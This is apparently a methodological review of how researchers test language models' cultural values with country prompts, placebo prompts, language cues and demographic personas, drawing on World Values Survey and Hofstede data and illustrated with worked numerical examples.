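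This result is a serious problem for studies of default answers. If a format change shifts a model's answers by as much as countries typically differ, a finding that its defaults are closer to Germany's answers than to Brazil's may not hold when the answer list is reversed. Comparisons between country prompts are safer, because a shift that affects the answers for Kenya and Sweden equally cancels out in the difference between them. Khan and colleagues did not test whether format changes affect country prompts equally, or measure how much the same changes would shift people's answers. Their reversal also changed the number attached to each answer, so it can't distinguish a tendency to choose the first option from a tendency to choose the number 1.

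A second stability test looked at choices instead of stated values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters under different conditions. The effects depended heavily on the dimension:

| Change in the task | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
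|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

Khan and colleagues calculated the effects for two conditions differently from those for three, so the rows are not directly comparable. They call the change of role trivial, which is doubtful. The hiring manager in their prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could well be a reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook. The effect of asking for reasons is harder to explain in this way.

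The second assumption, extrapolability, concerns how well a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. The models filled in Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, with 13 countries assigned to each model. Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller selection, and checked whether the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them, where 1 is perfect. This is a good reason not to judge overall alignment from one or two dimensions, but it isn't evidence of a defect peculiar to models, because the human data showed much the same pattern. Since only one model answered for each country, some of the model-based groups may also reflect differences between the models.

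Khan and colleagues tested steerability by having the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. The prompt told the models to imagine being from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. The researchers then divided the average distance between a model's set of answers and the human answers by the average distance between two countries' human answers. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models' answers are as close to people's answers as one country's are to another's. The ratio was 6.14 with this prompt and 1.94 with a second prompt, which a program had optimised using human answers to half of the questions.

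Khan and colleagues go too far in concluding that people from a different country would be better stand-ins than a steered model. The human data are national results, whereas a model at temperature 0 picks one option per question, so an individual human respondent could fail this test too. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on an item, they are 0.10 apart, but a citizen of the first who answers 0 is 0.45 from her own country's average, 4.5 times the distance between the countries.

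The ratio also doesn't show whether the Japan prompt brought answers closer to Japan than they were by default. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is more informative, because it shows how much a conclusion about steerability can depend on the prompt. The first prompt tells the model to convince readers, which is likely to encourage exaggeration.

The five models have since been superseded, and no one appears to have repeated these tests directly on the leading models of 2026. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) comes closest. It separates random variation, sensitivity to wording and cultural signal. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved individual models by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, a shift comparable to the distances between countries. GPT-4o passed the study's reliability threshold on only six of ten items. Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models but used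 only one wording per condition, so gains of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to the phrasing.

### Placebo prompts

A placebo prompt in a persona study adds text of the same form as the country phrase but with content that shouldn't matter, such as a house number. It serves the same purpose as the drug-free pill given to the control group in a drug trial, where taking any pill can change how patients feel.

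Mukherjee and colleagues used nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural (a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative), and five were placebos (a disease, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number). Each kind had 30 examples, and each example appeared in five wordings. With every resulting prompt, the models answered 50 items from each of four collections. Answers should depend on culture in two of these (etiquette and culturally aware inference) but not in the other two (school and college science, and everyday ethics). Each model gave 270,000 answers in total.

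For each item, the researchers counted how many of the five wordings led to each option, then computed the variance of these counts across the 30 examples. The variance is zero if replacing Japan with Morocco, or house 8 with house 44, makes no difference to the counts. If a model uses the cues sensibly, its answers should vary most when it gets cultural cues on culture-dependent items, and little otherwise.

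Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. Naming India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers to science questions, and naming biryani changed 14. One ethics item was about picking a neighbour's prized roses. Llama treated the statement as a matter of grammar and found it acceptable when told to answer as a learner of the programming language Groovy, but found it unacceptable when told to answer as a learner of Java.

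In their preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues cast doubt on cultural prompting in general. In the published version, they limit their doubts to models whose answers change with arbitrary cues, which fits the GPT-4 result better. None of the four collections is a value survey. Some of the placebos are also imperfect, since a hobby or a disease can hint at a place or a way of life, though a house number is less likely to.

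*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude on rating tasks. Some placebos shifted the ratings more than demographic descriptions did. However, the placebo shifts were about the same whichever placebo the prompt contained, while the demographic shifts varied more systematically with the attribute. It is therefore worth comparing several placebos and several countries, and checking the direction of each shift as well as its size.

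The more recent *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave simulated respondents lasting personal leanings so that their answers to different questions would fit together as real people's do. The error on this measure fell from 2.51 with ordinary demographic personas to between 1.65 and 1.70, depending on the model. With a placebo that replaced the leanings with hobbies and daily routines, the error was 2.10. The leanings clearly beat the placebo, but about half of the improvement also appeared with irrelevant details. Without this control, all of it would have seemed to come from the leanings.

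### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model rates the importance of religion from 0 to 1, with the options in both orders. The placebo sentence is "You live at house number 14".

| Option order | No added text | Placebo | Kenya | Kenya minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

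On average, the country prompt moves the answer by 0.21 and the placebo moves it by 0.06, which leaves 0.15 as the effect of Kenya itself. Reversing the options moves the default by 0.10, but this does not need to be subtracted too, because each row already compares Kenya with the placebo in the same order. The reversal does make the Kenya effect less certain. It raises the placebo answer by 0.10 and the Kenya answer by only 0.04, so the effect is 0.18 in one order and 0.12 in the other.

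One placebo is not enough, because house number 14 may have an unusual effect on the answer. With 19 placebos, the researcher can see how far irrelevant text usually moves the answer, which is the noise floor. If Kenya were just another irrelevant cue, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest shift.

The number of wordings depends on how much the remainder varies. Suppose that its standard deviation is 0.12 from one wording to another (s) and 0.10 between runs of the same wording (r). With n wordings and k runs of each, the margin of error at roughly 95 percent confidence is

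margin ≈ 2 × √((s² + r²/k) / n)

Ten wordings with ten runs each give a margin of 0.08, so a remainder of 0.15 is clearly above zero. Using all hundred runs on a single wording gives a margin of 0.24. A margin of 0.05 takes 25 wordings, and each further halving takes four times as many. A pilot study with about ten wordings is a sensible way to estimate s before choosing the final number of wordings.

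### What averaging over wordings can't remove

Tao and colleagues can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they averaged over ten wordings. *Fluent but Foreign* also used ten prompts for its cultural-map items, and repeated each one ten times. As the formula implies, if some phrasings happen to push answers up and others push them down, the average of ten is far more trustworthy than the result from any one of them, and an effect that remains in the average is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing.

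Averaging over wordings does not remove a bias that all the wordings share. If every version lists "very important" first, the average still includes the model's full preference for the first option. Averaging also doesn't correct for a missing neutral answer, or for refusals that are more common for some countries. If the word "Kenya" calls up a stereotype, it will do so in all ten versions. These biases need deliberate changes, such as a reversed scale or a placebo, because more paraphrases only make the biased average look more precise. Results from ten near-identical sentences are also weak evidence of how the model would react to a very different one.

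The average can also hide differences between wordings. If five versions produce "very happy" and five produce "not at all happy", the split comes from the phrasing, but the pooled answers look like those of a divided country. Researchers should therefore report the results for each wording alongside the average.

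## Checking whether answers move toward the named country's values

Even when naming a country in the prompt clearly changes a model's answers, the new answers may be no closer to those of people in that country. Tao and colleagues helped make the country prompt a standard remedy for cultural bias by testing it on 107 countries and territories. An earlier test, which had poor results, covered only five countries and one model, GPT-3.

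### The test on 107 countries

Tao and colleagues gave the ten items of the cultural map to five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. When the prompt named no country, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values. They differed more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were rather secular and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average.

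The country prompt reduced the average distance in every model:

| Model | Average distance by default | Average distance with country prompt | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The best average, 1.57, is still large. It is about as far as GPT-4o's default is from Uruguay.

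Results also varied widely between individual countries. For Jordan, the prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, about twelve times the default, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Luxembourg and Andorra had similar increases. For most of the countries with the largest increases, the default answers had been close to the country's values, but Taiwan's distance rose from an already high 2.40 to 3.94.

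### Why the share of improved countries misleads

Country prompts reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' values by 0.85 and GPT-3's by only 0.28, even though GPT-3 improved for 80 percent of countries and GPT-4o for 71 percent. The share of countries with an improvement doesn't measure the size of the improvements, and it depends heavily on where the model's default answers lie.

A prompted answer is an improvement only if it is closer to the country's point than the default answer is, so it must land inside a circle around that point whose radius is the default answer's distance from it. For GPT-4o, the radius is 0.20 for Finland and 4.10 for Jordan, so Jordan's circle has about 420 times the area. A move longer than 0.40 in any direction takes the model further from Finland. A move of length 1 in a random direction would bring it closer to Jordan 46 percent of the time.

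A prompt can move a model's answers closer to a country's values without containing any information about that country. GPT-4o's default position is near one edge of the map, so a phrase that pushed every answer toward the middle would bring the model closer to most countries, including Jordan, Libya and Ghana.

A wrong-country control can detect this. The researcher measures how close the model's answers are to Jordan's survey answers when the prompt names Jordan, and again when it names Brazil, Ghana or Vietnam. The result is evidence that the model used something specific to Jordan only if the Jordan prompt brings it closer than the others do. Reporting the gain separately for countries near the default and countries far from it also helps.

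### Undershooting and overshooting

The distance between a model's answer and a country's values doesn't show whether the answer fell short of those values or went past them. Suppose that on one axis a model's default is at 0 and the people of a country are at 2. A prompted answer at 1 has moved only half as far as it should, and one at 3 has gone too far, but both are at a distance of 1 from the people and both have a gain of 1.

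Dividing the move that the prompt caused by the move that was needed separates the two cases. With D for the default, R for the prompted answer and H for the people's answer,

progress = (R − D) / (H − D)

A value of 1 means the answer is on target. A value between 0 and 1 means it fell short, a value above 1 means it overshot, and a negative value means it moved away from the target.

| Prompted answer | Distance from the people | Gain | Progress | Result |
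|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | Wrong direction |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Undershoot |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | On target |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Overshoot |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | Overshoot, worse than the default |

When progress is above 2, the answer has overshot so far that it is further from the people's answers than the default was. This happened with the Russia prompt in the 2023 Anthropic study, where progress was 2.4 for the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable.

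On a map with two axes, the straight line from the default to the country replaces the single axis. If the country lies u to the right of the default and v above it, and the prompt moves the answer a to the right and b up, then

progress = (a·u + b·v) / (u² + v²)

sideways error = |a·v − b·u| / √(u² + v²)

If an invented country is at u = −3 and v = −2, and a prompt moves the answer by −3 horizontally and 0 vertically, the progress is 0.69 and the sideways error is 1.66. The answer matches the country's survival values exactly but does not move toward its traditional values, which the plain distance of 2 would not show.

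*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on eight models and eight countries, treats distance and direction separately. Country prompts often reduced the distance between a model's answers and the named country's values, but a shorter distance did not always coincide with a correct direction. With two axes, for example, answers can end up closer overall if they move a long way in the correct direction on one axis and a shorter way in the wrong direction on the other.

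Progress is a poor measure for countries close to the default, because the needed move is nearly zero. Jordan's final distance of 0.36 is so small compared with the 4.10 needed that its progress must be between 0.91 and 1.09, while Finland's could be anywhere from −11 to 13. The prompt for Finland moved GPT-4o's answers by between 2.23 and 2.63, but Tao and colleagues report the result only as a distance, so the direction of the error is unknown. GPT-4o may have exaggerated Nordic secularism and tolerance, or its answers may have become more traditional and more concerned with security than those of Finns. For such countries, the signed error R − H on each axis is more useful than progress. A positive vertical error for Finland would mean that the model's answers were more secular than those of real Finns.

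### Religion and homosexuality in eleven countries

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, *Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) provides the results needed to calculate progress for a real item, the importance of religion, rated from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The ten models averaged 2.79 when they answered in English "from the perspective of a human". The next table compares this default with the averages for English prompts that named a nationality.

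| Country | People | Country prompt | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt ("Arab" in the prompt) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Iran | 1.41 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 1.69 | 0.87 |
| India | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Brazil | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| United States | 2.30 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| Russia | 2.46 | 2.40 | 1.18 |
| Germany | 2.73 | 3.28 | −8.2 |
| Netherlands | 3.17 | 3.50 | 1.87 |
| China | 3.25 | 3.29 | 1.09 |
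| Japan | 3.26 | 2.99 | 0.43 |

Most of these results are good, and religion was among the items on which the models best matched human differences. Compared with what people say about themselves, the models portrayed Indians as somewhat more religious and the Dutch as less religious.

As with Finland, the progress figure for Germany is meaningless, because real Germans are only 0.06 from the default. The signed error still shows that the prompted models portrayed Germans as 0.55 points less religious than they are. If GPT-4o's Finns differ from real Finns in the same way, GPT-4o exaggerates their secular values, but that is only a guess from one item and a different set of models.

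The models' answers about homosexuality stayed much too close to their default. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked how justifiable it is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Indians averaged 2.74 and Turks 2.08, but the models averaged 8.17 for India and 7.87 for Turkey. The models' averages include runs in which only the prompt's language indicated the country, and naming the country did lower the ratings for both countries. Still, some models never answered below 5, whatever the prompt.

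The same ten models therefore overstated the importance of religion to Indians and understated Indian disapproval of homosexuality. The two items are on different axes of the cultural map, and a single distance can't show that the errors have different causes. Researchers should check the direction of the error on each item before they choose a correction, because a stronger instruction might help with an undershoot but would make an overshoot worse.

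### Naming the country or using its language

A researcher can also indicate a country by asking the question in its language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the two cues using 39 items from the World Values Survey and the 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire. They paired each of the eleven countries with one language, such as Hindi for India, and first-language speakers corrected the translations. The ten models gave 332,640 responses in total.

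Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded the prompts that gave no perspective and compared three other types: local-language prompts that asked for a human's perspective, local-language prompts that named the nationality, and English prompts that named the nationality. For each question or dimension, they calculated the correlation between the models' answers and the human data across countries. They also calculated the correlation across questions, which shows whether the models' whole set of answers for India, for example, resembles the set that Indians gave.

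| Correlation with human data | Local language | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across countries, World Values Survey | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across questions, World Values Survey | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On all three measures, naming the nationality helped more than using the local language. Adding the local language to a prompt that named the nationality barely changed the correlation across questions and lowered the correlations across countries.

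Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suggest that models have better access to comparative knowledge about cultures when prompted in English. Translation could also explain part of the result. The models get exactly the same question for every country when all the prompts are in English, but small differences in meaning between translations add variation unrelated to the countries' values. One exception to the general pattern was Japan, where combining language and nationality brought the answers on casual sex closer to the human average than either cue did alone.

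### How firmly the defaults hold

Across questions, a model's answers can correlate fairly well even with those of the wrong country, because people everywhere rate some things, such as parents beating their children, as hard to justify. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore compared each prompt with the prompts for the other ten countries. Prompts that named the right nationality matched its people's answers better by 0.16 on average, and prompts that only used the right language by 0.08.

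The models' answers matched those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States far better than those of people elsewhere, often when the prompt named another country. With the English prompt for an Indian person, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. For Turkey, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.72. Only the Arab prompt moved the models' answers well away from those of the four countries, but they still correlated more strongly with Iran's answers (0.67) than with Egypt's (0.48).

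This evidence also helps narrow down the cause of the Western skew. Tao and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the models' lean toward self-expression values: the English prompts, the mix of texts in the training data, and the values of American developers. The skew persisted in ten other languages, and models from Chinese and European companies had much the same pattern, so neither the English prompts nor the developers' nationality can fully explain it.

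Training data remains a likely cause, but official language support doesn't explain the results. Llama 3.1 officially supports Hindi and Portuguese but not Dutch or Japanese, yet it matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil. "Western" is a loose label for the group, which includes Japan because Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch.

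### When language moves answers more

In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave 15 models the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire of 62 statements that scores respondents from −10 to 10 on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. The models took the test in English as citizens of the 50 most populous countries, then in up to 33 official languages without a nationality, and finally with both a nationality and an official language.

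For each model, Helwe and colleagues found the centre of its results under each condition and measured how far the individual results were from it. The average distance was 1.24 when only the nationality changed, 3.15 when only the language changed and 3.00 when both did. They also tested matched pairs, such as a Canadian persona in French and in English. Changing the language made a statistically significant difference in 19 of 30 comparisons, and adding a nationality did so in 11.

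These distances measure how much the answers move, but without human data they can't show whether the answers move in the right direction. The two studies largely agree on the size of the movement. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the answers varied between countries about as much when only the language changed as when the English prompt named a nationality. On Hofstede's items, language caused more variation. However, the variation due to language corresponded less closely to how people's answers differ. The four newer models in the 2026 workshop comparison showed the same pattern.

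Translation may also have inflated the language effect in the political test. Helwe and colleagues used Google Translate and didn't have native speakers correct the output. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to everything, which they suspect may be due to the translation. Some of the models were very small and failed the test in many languages. But size isn't the main reason for the result, because GPT-4o also moved much more with the language (3.41) than with the nationality (1.25). The two studies also asked about different subjects. A statement about economic policy may evoke the political debates of a language's speakers more than a question about the importance of friends does, but neither study tested this.

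Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) had already reported, in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in Chinese and English. To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the country it names, researchers need to test every combination of the two. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) does this with prompts in English and Chinese that name the United States, China or no country.

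A smaller study with this design shows how much the answer depends on the question. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that a friend had no energy and found it hard to concentrate. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

The country changed GPT-4o's depression rating slightly more than the language did (2.3 points versus 1.5). English raised its recommendation score by 8.9 points, while the country had no significant effect. Both affected DeepSeek's recommendation, and the language effect was 31 points when the scenario was set in China but 17 when it was set in the United States. These results don't support a general claim that one cue is stronger, even for a single model.

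These ratings come from one short scenario, and the study has no human answers to the same prompts. DeepSeek also gave a depression rating of 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese, so repeated runs don't always show meaningful variation.

### Could the model be recalling the survey?

A model's answers may also match the survey data closely because the model memorized published results. The World Values Survey's results are public, by country and by wave, and researchers, journalists and encyclopedias repeat them. A model's training data may have included the finding that Jordanians rate the importance of God very highly, and the model could reproduce the figure when a prompt names Jordan. A match of this kind wouldn't show that the model can predict what Jordanians think about questions nobody has asked them. Tao and colleagues used only published items, so their design can't distinguish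 memorization from prediction.

Recall of published tables can't explain all the results. A model that simply repeated the tables would not rate homosexuality near 8 out of 10 for India or place Finland so far from its real position. The Hofstede results are also hard to attribute to copying, because the public data contain countries' scores on the six dimensions but not the average answers to the individual questions, which the models had to answer. With English country prompts, the models still matched the differences between countries on individualism well (correlation 0.78). But a model may have been trained on many texts that describe Americans as individualists, and could give answers that fit that description. This is more general than remembering a table, though it still depends on earlier research.

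The cleanest test uses questions whose results were not public when the model's training data ended. A new wave of the World Values Survey would not rule out memorisation, because countries barely move on the cultural map from one wave to the next, and a model that had memorised the old results would do well on the new ones too. Researchers could instead look at items on which opinion has changed, or write new questions on the same topics and ask them of new samples of people. They would have to keep the human results private until the models had answered.

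New questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to recall, so the test also needs a simple forecast for comparison, such as the average answer in neighbouring countries. In an invented example, the model's average error is 0.10 on questions with published answers and 0.18 on new questions, while the forecast's is 0.20 on both. Because the forecast's error doesn't change, the new questions are probably not harder in general. The model's advantage over the forecast shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, which suggests that most of it came from results the model had already seen. If the advantage stayed near 0.10, recall of the published answers would be an unlikely explanation for it.

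## Adding demographic detail and checking the spread within a country

A country prompt can produce the right average answer even when the simulated people disagree far less than the country's real people. Comparing averages can't detect this fault, which is called within-country flattening. In the invented example below, surveyed people and a model's simulated people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5.

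| Answer | Surveyed people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 15% | 0% |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance | 1.60 | 0.10 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A person who answers 1 or 5 is two steps from the mean and contributes 4, while a person who answers 2 or 4 contributes 1. The variance is therefore 0.30 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.60 for the surveyed people and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for the simulated people. The two groups have the same mean, but the simulated variance is only about 6 percent of the surveyed variance.

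A pollster who relied on this simulation would conclude that nobody feels strongly about the statement, although 30 percent of people chose one of the end points. A researcher who used it to plan a survey would recruit only a sixteenth of the respondents needed, because the sample size required for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance.

Simulated respondents often vary too little, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* describes as a consistent research finding. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that answers to "typical person" and country prompts cluster much more tightly on the cultural map than people's answers do. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models lose much of the spread in well-being but largely keep the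 relationship between well-being and socioeconomic position. A model can therefore be roughly right about the difference between rich and poor people and still make the people in each group too alike.

### Where the disagreement gets lost

Sometimes the prompt itself causes a model to repeat one answer. A question about the average Kenyan calls for a single answer, so a model that gives the same one a hundred times has made no mistake. Researchers can avoid this by asking about individuals or by asking what percentage of Kenyans would choose each option. Asking for percentages may be better for a researcher who needs only the distribution, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites evidence that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate its members.

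Tuning is another cause. Developers tune most chat models with human feedback. People compare or rate responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, examined the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the answers in American opinion polls. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been tuned in this way, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and its approval rating for President Biden was above 99 percent.

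To find out what the model had lost, the researchers sharpened the human distributions until nearly everyone in a group gave the group's most common answer. The answers of text-davinci-003 closely matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. The model had learned each group's majority view and dropped the minority views, which set it apart from the other eight models.

Raising the temperature looks like an easy way to bring the disagreement back. If p is the model's probability for an option and T is the temperature, the option's new share is

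share = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

Suppose a model gives option 3 a probability of 0.99 and each of the other four options 0.0025. It chooses option 3 in 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 83 percent at a temperature of 2. The variance of its answers would reach 1.60, the variance among the surveyed people's answers, at a temperature of about 7.4, which is far above what model providers usually allow.

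That match would be an accident, because the shares approach 20 percent each as the temperature rises, whatever people in the country think. Raising the temperature also never changes how the options rank by probability, so if people are split between 1 and 5 and the model's most likely answer is 3, it remains 3 at every temperature. The extra variation is between runs, not between people, so the same simulated person can oppose divorce in one run and approve of it in the next.

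### How much spread demographics can restore

Many researchers replace the bare country prompt with profiles that state a person's age, religion, education or party. How much this can help depends on how much such groups differ in real life. Suppose the surveyed people in the example belong to two religious groups of equal size.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 9% |
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
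| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 9% | 21% |
| Mean | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Variance | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The variance of the whole population has two parts:

total variance = variance between the group means + average variance within the groups

Each group's mean is 0.4 from the overall mean of 3.0, so the first part of the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The second part is 1.44, for a total of 1.60. Religion explains 0.16 / 1.60 = 10 percent of the variance, a share called R².

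Suppose a model has the exact distribution of answers for both groups. If each simulated person gives the most common answer in their group, everyone answers 3 and the variance is zero. If each gives their group's mean, the variance is 0.16. It reaches 1.60 only if the simulated people in each group differ from one another as much as the real members do. Adding age and education would somewhat raise the share of the variance that the profiles explain, but a model that gives one answer per profile will still miss all the disagreement among people who share that profile.

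### Early tests on American groups

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether describing a group in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that group's opinions. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 American groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people. They described the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical answer or an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. To measure closeness, they divided the Wasserstein distance by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from 1.

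Every model except ada, a base model (one trained only to predict internet text), moved modestly closer to the groups. The gains were about equal for all groups, so the models still represented some groups better than others. The gains are also probably overstated, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of the three descriptions came closest to the human answers, and someone without the human data couldn't make that choice.

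The closeness score also needs careful interpretation, because spread-out answers can score well even when they are random. Against the surveyed people in the first table, a model that picked options at random would score 0.95, while the flattened simulation would score 0.78 even though its mean is exactly right. This may partly explain why, without steering, ada scored 0.822 for political moderates and text-davinci-003 only 0.705.

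Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how much of the variation in people's judgements a persona could explain. They took ten datasets in which people had judged texts, for example as toxic, polite or ironic, and used regression to predict the judgements from what was known about each person. These variables explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance, and differences between the texts usually explained far more. Similar variables explained 72 percent of the variance in votes in the 2012 American presidential election, though those variables included political attitudes and habits such as media use as well as demographics.

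In a second test, models predicted the answers of 600 Americans to 21 questions from the same election survey, using a smaller and a larger set of persona variables for each question. The models predicted better when the variables explained more of the variance in the human answers. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81 percent of the variance that a regression on these variables could explain. This is impressive because the researchers had fitted the regression to the human answers, while the model had seen no examples. But when the variables explained less than 10 percent of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none of it.

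Personas changed the models' answers by small amounts. When the models judged texts, personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly, so that a prediction had to move only from 3 to 4, for example. They helped less where opinions covered the whole scale, which is also where flattening distorts the results most.

A persona's benefit needs to be compared with that of a placebo prompt. For Llama-2-70b, adding a profile raised the explained variance in toxicity ratings by 23 percentage points, although the profile variables explained only 3 percent of the variance in people's ratings. Most of that gain probably came from something other than knowledge of the groups, such as a longer prompt that made the task clearer.

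All of these models are obsolete, and newer ones may be better at using weak signals. But the human data limits newer models too. If age and religion explain 5 percent of the variation in people's answers to a question, no model can use age and religion alone to explain much more.

### Full profiles in the World Values Survey

More recently, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) built each profile from a real person's record in the American part of the World Values Survey. A profile gave the person's sex, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, but not their political party. Two small open models, Llama-2-13B from 2023 and the newer Qwen3-4B, answered 31 questions for each person, for a total of more than 70,000 cases per model. For comparison, a matching prompt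 left out the profile.

The next table shows how often the model chose the same option as the person, followed by a score that gives partial credit for close answers on ordered scales.

| Model | Exact match without profile | Exact match with profile | Soft score without profile | Soft score with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 0.627 | 0.627 |
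| Random guessing | 27.3% | n/a | 0.537 | n/a |

Adding a profile of eight facts about each person barely changed the scores overall or on most questions, but a few questions shifted more. For example, both models matched people's confidence in the United Nations more often with the profile. For people who had never had a job, however, Llama's exact matches fell from 39.2 to 30.6 percent.

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that personas significantly degrade performance in many cases. None of the overall differences between the two prompts was statistically significant. Only six of about 180 subgroup comparisons were significant, even at a lenient threshold where about 18 would be expected by chance. Two of those six concerned farm owners, a group of only four people. It is safer to conclude that the profiles didn't help and that results for very small groups are unreliable.

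The test also can't show whether the profiles restored the spread, because exact matching favours flattened answers. In the first table, a model that always answers 3 matches 30 percent of people. A model whose answers have exactly the right distribution but are assigned to people at random matches only 21.5 percent. A study of spread has to compare variances or whole distributions.

Survey records contain a limited number of attributes, so some researchers let a model invent the rest of the persona. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that current ways of generating personas lead to systematic biases in later tasks. According to Taday Morocho and colleagues' summary of the work, simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as the model generated more attributes.

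### Subgroups in Singapore

Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities and several major religions, which makes it a demanding test of whether models can predict how subgroups within one country answer. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 World Values Survey questions. They formed 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 25 to 34, and asked models for each subgroup's most common answer. GPT-4.1, the best of the untuned models, got 57.4 percent right on a set of 48 subgroups.

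The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, training them further on the most common answers of the other 50 subgroups. The training data covered Buddhists in general and Chinese women, for instance, but not Chinese Buddhists. On the 48 new combinations, average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. Sailor2-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, gained the most, rising from 35.6 to 72.0 percent and overtaking GPT-4.1. Free-text answers improved little. When another model compared the fine-tuned models' written answers with those of GPT-4.1, their average win rate was only 1.1 points higher than before fine-tuning.

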